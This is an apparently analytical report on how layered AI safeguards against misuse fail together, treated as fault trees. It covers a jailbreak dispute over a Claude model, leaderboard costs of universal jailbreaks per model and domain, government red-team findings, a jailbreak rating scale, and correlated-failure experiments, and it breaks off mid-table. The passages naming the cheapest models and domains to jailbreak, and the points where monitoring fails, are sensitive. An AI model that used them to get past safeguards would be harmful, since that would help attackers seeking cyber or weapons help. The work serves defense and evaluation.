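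On June 30 Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, and said nobody had found a universal one. At launch, however, it had acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one during a brief test. The research organization FAR.AI later compared the cost of jailbreaking leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The definition of "universal" affects how reassuring such statements are. In a footnote to its launch announcement, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The June 30 definition requires only that a prompt unlock an entire class of harmful behaviors. A technique that unlocked most cyberattack tasks but failed on a few could meet the later definition without meeting the earlier one.

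The Amazon bypass also fits the minor category less neatly than Anthropic suggests. In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. It classed fixing simple or known flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. It also said that Fable 5 blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report seems to belong in the high-risk category. Anthropic replies that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. That is a good reason to think Fable 5's output did little harm, but the classifiers still let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

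### The tree for one forbidden answer

The first top event is that Fable 5 gives one answer that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block, including answers in the safety margin. For this to happen, the model has to answer instead of refusing (R), and the classifiers have to miss both the request and the answer (C). The nominal cut set is therefore {R, C}, of order two. Monitoring is not in the cut set, just as it wasn't for a single answer in the four-layer example, and neither are outside reports.

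The table sets out how the reported bypass affected each layer.

| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | Effect of the reported bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, as the model processes it | While the model answers | The model answered; whether its training covered such requests is unknown |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | During the conversation | Defeated |
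| Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Requests that a classifier has blocked | After a block | Never came into play |
| Monitoring | Up to 30 days of stored traffic | Afterward | Unknown |
| Outside reports | Techniques that people submit | After somebody finds a technique | Not defeated; a report led to the new classifier |

The actual order is one whether or not Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse the request, which is uncertain, but the two explanations call for different repairs. Fixing flaws in a codebase is ordinary work for an AI model that writes software, so Anthropic may never have trained Fable 5 to refuse it. In that case R was close to certain from the start, like the isolation valve that nearly always closes, and the classifiers were the only barrier. If Anthropic did train the model to refuse, one prompt defeated both the training and the classifiers. Anthropic responded with a new classifier,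 which would fit the first explanation but also the second, since a small classifier is quicker to retrain than the model it protects.

Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and that perfect resistance is probably impossible for now. It doesn't claim that its own safeguards rule out this top event.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, a blocked user might still get much the same answer. This supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass gave away little, but it also means that the new classifier mainly protects abilities that the Amazon researchers were not shown to have reached.

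### The tree for a sustained cyberattack

The second top event is a sustained cyberattack that would not have been possible without Fable 5. Real attacks have many stages, but three are enough for an example: finding a vulnerability (V), writing an exploit for it (X), and spreading through the victim's network (N). Each letter means that the attacker has obtained expert-level ability at that stage. A universal jailbreak (U) would supply all three at once. Monitoring also has to miss the attack (M), and no outside report may lead to a fix in time (D). With a plus sign for OR, as before, the tree reads

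(U + VXN)MD = UMD + VXNMD

The two cut sets have orders three and five. But if an attacker keeps a technique secret, D is nearly certain, so the sets of real barriers are {U, M} and {V, X, N, M}, which have orders two and four.

The Amazon bypass completed either none or half of the second set, depending on which account is right. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. If so, V and X have not occurred, and the attacker still has to get past all four barriers. In the account Mayer Brown summarizes, the technique supplied both V and X, so only N and M remain.

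The order also depends on the attacker. A novice needs help spreading through a network, but a foreign intelligence service already employs people who can do it. N is close to certain for such a service, so monitoring would be the only barrier left in the more alarming version. The public cannot judge how strong that barrier is. Anthropic gives no figure in its June posts for how often monitoring catches a working jailbreak, and does not mention whether monitoring detected the Amazon researchers.

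Anthropic's own tests suggest that one of the two top events is much harder to cause than the other. In one evaluation, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task with the model's help, and could restart or rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic reported no successful jailbreaks of the system it offers to customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the Claude models that broke into real computer systems during tests were deliberately run without cyber safeguards. Those incidents are therefore not evidence against these layers.

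Some routes avoid Fable 5's classifiers. Stolen weights would add {L, S} to both trees, as in the four-layer example. Someone who took over a Glasswing partner's account could use Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Monitoring also covers that account, so this route requires both a stolen account and a monitoring failure, which gives it order two.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

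The government's stated reason for the restrictions was the risk of military use abroad. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a rule on technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The link between the restrictions and the jailbreak comes from Anthropic's understanding of the government's concern, and from press reports.

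In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments happen at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

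The case for acting on one bypass is strongest if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which has the time to search for a universal jailbreak and the staff to carry out the stages the model won't help with. Amazon's researchers found their method within days of the release, which is some evidence that a determined search would find more. A government that waits for a complete cut set before acting won't act until the attack happens. Anthropic had also spent months warning about what models of this class could do, and The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls it ironic that the company then had to argue that rival models had similar abilities.

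Anthropic replied that the order was disproportionate to the finding. It said it had designed its safeguards on the assumption that jailbreaks would occur, and aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring. It argued that no company could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall one with hundreds of millions of users. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

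Each side had reasons to see the matter as it did. Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product, weeks after confidentially filing to go public. The administration had already blacklisted the company on national security grounds, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

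The public evidence supports Anthropic on the narrower point. No published account describes a complete cut set for a sustained attack, and the company named eight models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat, so the bypass cannot fully explain the order. A fear of the model itself reaching foreign intelligence services would explain it better. Counting the remaining layers does not address that fear, because the layer that matters most against a skilled attacker is monitoring, which outsiders cannot check.

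### Changes to the safeguards after July

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. The classifier still blocks requests for work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology and toxicology, but those requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5.

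A narrower margin need not weaken the barrier. If the classifier has become better at telling a question about lab results from one about enhancing a virus, it can allow the first without missing more of the second. But a jailbreak no longer has to get as far past the boundary to reach something dangerous. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish an error rate alongside the 85 percent.

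Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1, an upgraded model with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic says the new model's cybersecurity safeguards stop 60 percent fewer harmless requests, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits. So at least some answers that required a jailbreak in June were permitted less than three months later, which changed the top event in the fault tree for such an answer.

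The same release changed the monitoring layer. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until Anthropic finishes a planned system that stores customers' data in cloud infrastructure the customers control. In June, Anthropic had presented 30-day retention as part of its defense in depth because it lets the company investigate jailbreaks. Without stored traffic, Anthropic can't look back over a customer's requests for an attack spread across many of them. Unless another check replaces this review, M is nearly certain and {U, M} is in effect a first-order cut set. An attacker would have to be an eligible customer or take over one's account, so the risk depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses and protects these customers.

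### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

During the June dispute, the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft scale in July. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks used for cyberattacks. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum was taking comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime. The framework scores four components, each from 0 to 3. The descriptions below follow Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

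| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Comparable to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs skilled people to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

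The scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other components can change the rating. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the capability gain is 0, and the rating barely depends on how easily others could find or use the technique. If the bypass yielded new vulnerabilities and working exploits, the gain might be as high as 3. The framework would have given the two sides a common vocabulary in June, but they would still have needed to agree on what the technique could do.

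The score for capability gain also changes over time, because scorers compare the model with the tools available at the time. In its July draft, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anybody else would have scored high, but one that found it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

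None of the four components measures how many layers a jailbreak defeats. A capability gain of 3 suggests that every safeguard acting on the answer failed, but a low score does not show that any of them held. Suppose one technique gets a trivial answer past a classifier on a subject that refusal training never covered, and another gets an equally trivial answer by defeating both refusal training and the classifiers. The two could receive identical scores, although the second reveals a common-cause failure that might later let through a more harmful answer. The components also don't measure whether monitoring would detect the technique in use, so they cannot distinguish {U} from {U, M}.

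Anthropic's July draft came closer to recording this. It let reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if it could combine with other known findings to create a materially greater risk, as could happen when several narrow jailbreaks together complete a cut set like {V, X, N, M}. A rating could also carry a separate note listing which layers failed, which held and which nobody tested. Developers might not want to publish such a note, since attackers could use it to decide where to look next, but they could share it with one another and with government testers.

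## Searching for universal jailbreaks: what testers found and what it cost

The Jailbreak Rating Framework describes jailbreaks that have already been found. Testers have also measured how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, which matters because one universal jailbreak can take the place of several separate failures. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two leading models and none on two others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found one on every system it has tested. These results come from different kinds of search, so they don't contradict each other.

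### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They assembled 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests, which outside experts reviewed, ask for specific technical content with little legitimate use. The other half are less technical but openly state a harmful aim.

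The team collected 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tried 1,500 combinations on each model, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by one experienced tester. It fixed every combination in advance and never adjusted an attack in response to a model's replies.

Each combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tested the combinations that passed on all 72 requests, and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of them in at least one domain.

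| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The totals are more likely too low than too high. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the team's automated graders missed about 24 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the failed attempts as successful.

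FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), reports 448 "distinct" jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, which exploit fewer than 448 separate flaws. The expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, and 77 percent of the resulting combinations were universal on Grok, compared with 6 percent of random combinations. On Gemini, the figures were 46 and 2 percent. Expert-guided attacks did best in the same domains as random ones, which suggests the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Repairing one of those weaknesses might stop many combinations at once.

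The team also tested some slightly older models and found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or of Claude Opus 4.8, which was Fable 5's fallback at launch.

### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of screening each combination cheaply, confirming the promising ones and stopping at the first success. This estimate corrects for near-duplicates and is usually higher. For cyber requests to Grok it is $206, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24, though almost any attacker could afford either amount.

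The $14,200 figure is a minimum cost estimated from failed attempts, and nobody found a jailbreak at that price. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed, and FAR.AI converts that limit into a cost. If it had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the minimum would have roughly doubled without any change to the model. The figure also applies only to this set of techniques, so somebody with a different method might pay much less.

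These costs include only what a provider charges for queries. They leave out the attacker's labor and the risk of getting caught, which could be considerable. About one in 16 random combinations was universal on Grok, and the first round of screening sends 40 harmful requests per combination. An attacker who copied the procedure would therefore send about 640 harmful requests, on average, to find one that works, giving a provider that monitors its accounts many chances to notice.

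The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. The results also depend on the choice of requests. Without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol answered none of FAR.AI's 72 biology requests. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which used other questions, the model refused only 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent.

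### Missing layers and shared failures

A universal jailbreak is a shared failure of several layers only if those layers were actually present. FAR.AI's results give some evidence of whether they were, because the team also sent every request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's system rejected it before the model produced any output. The table shows those rates next to the estimated cost for an attacker who stops at the first success.

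| Domain | Grok 4.5: plain requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 0–3% | $307 |
| Biological | 81–83% | More than $14,200 | 97–100% | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3–8% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Biology is the only domain where both providers blocked most plain requests before the model answered, and the only one where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The same techniques worked on the same models in the other domains. This is what we would expect if the early check acted as a second barrier in biology and was missing or weak elsewhere.

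Other explanations are possible. Both developers may have put more refusal training into biology, and the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks there, more than in any other domain. Defenses other than an early check can also work. Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in all five domains, but GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked almost none of the chemical ones and still held. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. FAR.AI's count of early rejections would not include answers stopped this way.

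Most of Gemini's 249 jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about whether layers fail together. In domains such as explosives, the input classifier rarely blocked even undisguised requests, so a jailbreak had little need to defeat it. Gemini still refused nearly all of these requests when FAR.AI asked them plainly, but its refusal training was not enough to stop combined techniques.

FAR.AI recommends filling such gaps with separate checks on requests, answers, the model's reasoning and its internal activity. It compares the result to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine. That comparison holds only if the engine failure doesn't disable other systems, as it did on Flight 232.

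FAR.AI also turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of the known techniques, alone or in easily found combinations, reliably gets operational help in the five domains. FAR.AI says developers can meet it with defenses that other companies already use and have described publicly. If a model fails, attackers can break it with methods that competitors know how to stop. Passing does not show that a model is secure, because the standard covers only the techniques on its list. The standard is a fixed requirement, like the single-failure criterion for reactors.

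### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing and more than 30 leading AI systems. The institute works with AI companies to attack their safeguards, and it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with the leading developers, Davies reports the same result but says the attacks have become much harder.

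The best evidence that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find comes from comparing two models, which the institute does not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the model to answer biological misuse requests. On the second, a universal jailbreak for the same kind of request required a new technique and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

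The order of the smallest cut set had not changed, because one jailbreak was enough against either model. An analyst who looked only at order would have seen no progress. The institute says such progress came after companies added layers and put more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks. This is a good argument for layers even when a single technique can defeat them all, because a technique that must defeat more layers at once is harder to find.

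The institute has also reported on models that FAR.AI tested. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many turns. FAR.AI found none on the same model. The security vendor Penligent writes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing before launch, some of which took only hours to develop. By this account, OpenAI reproduced and fixed those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

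These findings are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros because the two tests worked differently. FAR.AI sent fixed combinations of known techniques and scored the replies, while the institute's experts can study a refusal, change the attack and try again, with the company's cooperation. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be particularly effective against the models that best resist fixed ones. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was never meant to be the hardest possible. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* shows how much persistence can matter. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded about 3 percent of the time in a single turn and 25 percent when the attacker could continue the conversation, although some other models resisted attacks better in long conversations than in short ones.

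Hiring an adaptive expert may also be cheaper. An expert who needs ten hours to break a model would cost less than $14,200 if charging under $1,420 an hour. FAR.AI's figure is therefore not the price of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it indicates that people without such expertise, who depend on techniques already in circulation, would have a hard time.

Developers also search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches before releasing GPT-5.6, or about 80 years of work for a single A100. If Penligent's account is right, the institute's experts still found jailbreaks that this search had missed or that OpenAI had not yet fixed.

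FAR.AI's July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models are not necessarily harder to break. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had to adjust the refusal boundaries of two later models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A single update can also improve resistance by one measure and worsen it by another. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer version.

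### Several providers and one attacker

An attacker whom one company turns away can try another, so each company's model is an input to an OR gate for the top event "somebody gets a leading model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests". The four models FAR.AI tested give four first-order cut sets, each consisting of one universal jailbreak. Every additional provider adds a cut set, and the blocking set has to include every provider.

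An attacker can choose the company whose model costs least to jailbreak, so the average cost across companies is irrelevant. For chemical requests, FAR.AI estimated that the cheapest route was through Grok, at $102. If SpaceXAI had made Grok as resistant as Fable 5, the cheapest route would have been through Gemini, at $307. If Anthropic had instead made Fable 5 ten times as resistant, the attacker's cost would have stayed at $102.

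In biology, all four models resisted FAR.AI's fixed combinations of techniques, so a novice who relied on those techniques could not have succeeded by switching between the models. The OR gate stayed closed, at least to this kind of attack. This protection depended on all four companies, and a fifth provider with weak safeguards could have undone it. Openly released models, which no hosted safeguards protect, are also inputs to the gate.

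However, a weakly protected model matters only if it is capable of supporting the harm. The UK institute built a simulated company network that it did not expect any model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts with its cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An older model is no use for an attack that difficult, even if it is easy to jailbreak. The safeguards on the few models that can do it are therefore real barriers, but they stop being so as other developers catch up. The institute calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for an ability that will later be cheap and widely available.

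The OR gate also gives each company an excuse for lapses in its safeguards, because a lapse adds little to the total risk if another model already supplies the same dangerous answer. Anthropic made this argument about the Amazon bypass. The argument can be correct for each company in turn and still leave every route open. This is the best reason for a common minimum like FAR.AI's, since no company can close every route alone and each has less reason to do its share while the others have not done theirs.

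FAR.AI's figures omit the risk that an attacker will be detected while moving between providers. Its announcement describes the attacker as racing to find a vulnerable model before security staff notice the attempts. But a ban at one company does not affect the attacker's access to others unless the companies share information.

### Measuring effort instead of counting layers

If one jailbreak can always defeat the layers, a developer might still be able to argue that its model is safe because the jailbreak takes too long to find or doesn't last. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

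The main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a set threshold. It rests on three others:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one known pathway. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and works on the project for more than two weeks.
- While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, help along that pathway keeps the risk below the threshold.
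- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

Most of the work supports the second claim. The developer hires testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how many answers each tester obtains per hour of effort. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded effort, because an actual ban would interrupt the measurements. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer also collects jailbreaks from its own logs, the internet and paid reports, buys them on black markets if they are cheap enough for a novice, and retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to patch them.

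A formula then turns effort into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage done by a successful one, f(t) the density that describes how long novices keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The yearly risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards enter the formula through p. Suppose a novice makes Q useful requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r). Then

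p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without them

Novices reach the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its assistant and compares the difference with the threshold.

In a hypothetical example, ten novices a year start a project that takes 90 requests, which is 30 days at three requests a day without safeguards. Anyone who finishes has a 10 percent chance of success. If 40 percent of them would keep going for 30 days, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. If safeguards add another 30 days and only 10 percent would keep going for 60, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year.

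This calculation doesn't include the number of layers, but a shared failure changes how E grows with the number of requests. If a narrow jailbreak takes two hours to find and works for one request, the 90 requests take 180 hours of evasion. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find works for all 90, so the total falls to seven hours and nearly all of the safeguards' benefit disappears. Detection and patching can restore the benefit by forcing the attacker to search again, as the next table shows under the assumption that every new search also takes seven hours.

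| When the developer patches each universal jailbreak | Searches in 30 days | Hours of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 7 |
| After a week | 5 | 35 |
| After a day | 30 | 210 |

A universal jailbreak that lasts only a day allows three useful requests and takes more work per request than the narrow ones. At eight hours a day, the extra 210 hours of work take about 26 days, close to the 30 days in the example. So a first-order cut set may be tolerable if the event takes a lot of work to cause and the developer quickly undoes it. This analysis improves on counting layers because it includes what happens after the first failure.

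Clymer and colleagues also simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everybody and the developer can't block it. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices who start using the jailbreak still need a long time to finish their projects. The developer has promised to respond within one month, by restricting access to the model if nothing else works. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a company can restrict access within hours, although it acted on a government order.

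### Where the effort argument fails

The month's allowance begins when the developer learns about the jailbreak. In the simulation, the developer must notice it within two months to respond in time. Noticing it that soon is plausible if people post the jailbreak online or sell it. If an attacker keeps it secret, the only traces are in the developer's own logs, and the testers' continued searching helps only if they happen to find the same technique. The case therefore depends on monitoring as heavily as {U, M} does.

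Sharing also weakens the argument. The effort curves describe people who each do their own searching, but once one person publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it without searching. The authors allow for this by letting their testers use whatever novices could find or buy, and by giving everyone the jailbreak at once in the simulation. But they assume that its release does not change how many people try, and a widely advertised jailbreak might attract people who would never have started otherwise. Risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts would double the risk and shorten the three months.

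Subtracting a baseline is a problem when there are several providers, because each developer's baseline is the world without its own assistant but with everyone else's models. If Grok already gives a novice the same help for $102, another model with equally weak safeguards adds almost no risk and can pass its own safety case. Every developer could pass this way while the total risk stayed high. A regulator could prevent this by setting one threshold for all providers together, or by making each developer calculate its baseline as if the other models were properly protected.

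The restriction to novices excludes attackers such as the foreign military-intelligence services that the US government cited in the Fable 5 dispute. The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Those inputs would be even harder to estimate for such attackers, because a company cannot easily hire testers with comparable skill and patience.

The most serious limit is speed. The authors acknowledge that their case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or develop quickly, and leave those for later work. In 2025 they could reasonably picture a project lasting months. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to break into the UK institute's simulated network, at a cost of $168 in model use. Real networks may have defenders who would slow or stop an attack. But if an attacker could get that performance from a jailbroken model, a patch 24 hours later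 would come too late, and so might a ban. M would then drop out of the tree for a complete cyberattack, as it did for a single harmful answer, and {U, M} would become {U}.

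## Experiments on whether safeguard layers fail together

Safeguard layers can fail together because someone searched for a universal jailbreak that defeats several of them, or because the same inputs are difficult for all of them. Software engineers measured the second effect in the 1980s, using programs that students had written separately. In 2026 researchers repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, and others measured joint failures among the safeguards around AI models and agents.

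### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. A mistake in one version does no harm as long as most of the others don't share it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million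 random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong or if it crashed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But as many as eight programs failed on the same case. Even if every program had failed on 1 percent of the cases, a higher rate than any of them had, independent failures would make eight fail on the same case less than once in 5,000 experiments of this size. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, quotes the researchers as rejecting the independence model at the 99 percent confidence level.

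Knight and Leveson had expected this because they suspected that people working alone on a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes, for example at boundary conditions. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment involved.

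Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write programs from the same specification, using 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case screen. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs shared bugs even when they came from different companies' agents or were in different languages. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a second repetition from the same year, by Nogueira and colleagues, which also found substantial shared failure.

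Voting still made the AI-written programs about three times as reliable. A single program failed 387 times per million cases on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, the average group would have failed less than once per million cases, several hundred times less often than a single program.

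### How unequal difficulty produces joint failures

A layer's marginal failure rate is how often it fails, regardless of whether the other layers fail. The joint failure rate of two layers is how often both fail on the same input. If two layers fail independently and each misses 10 percent of harmful requests, 1 percent of harmful requests get past both.

Suppose, however, that half of the requests are easy to recognize as harmful and half are hard. Each layer misses 2 percent of the easy ones and 18 percent of the hard ones, which still averages 10 percent. Within each group the layers fail independently. The joint miss rate is then

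0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0164

or 1.64 percent. Nothing connects the two layers, and they share no defect. But nine out of ten requests that get past one layer are hard ones, so the other layer faces a more difficult mixture than usual and misses 16.4 percent of it instead of 10 percent.

Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software in 1985. In the form that Ghanem uses for an AI system that writes code and another that checks it, the joint failure rate is

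(average rate of A × average rate of B) + covariance of A's and B's rates

where the covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. In the example it is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, because each layer's miss rate lies 8 percentage points above or below its average.

The covariance can also be negative. If the second layer missed 18 percent of the requests that are easy for the first and 2 percent of those that are hard for it, the joint miss rate would be 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 percent, which is lower than if the layers failed independently. Layers that work in different ways are valuable mainly because they may miss different requests.

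Researchers often summarize dependence with a correlation coefficient, φ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when two layers fail on exactly the same inputs. In the 1.64 percent example, φ is 0.07. When failures are rare, even a small correlation can add a lot to the joint failure rate.

### Seven defenses around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured joint failures among seven defenses around Vicuna-7B, a small, openly released language model. They deliberately chose a model with weak refusal training, because they couldn't tell whether a safeguard fails together with others if it never fails. They ran an automated search three times against each defense, trying to get the model to carry out 100 harmful requests. The search adapted its prompts to the defense it faced. The table shows how often it succeeded.

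| Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse | 75% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early layer | 75% |
| Surface statistic | Flags text with unusual characters or words | 74% |
| Middle probe | Reads the model's internal activity at a middle layer | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% |
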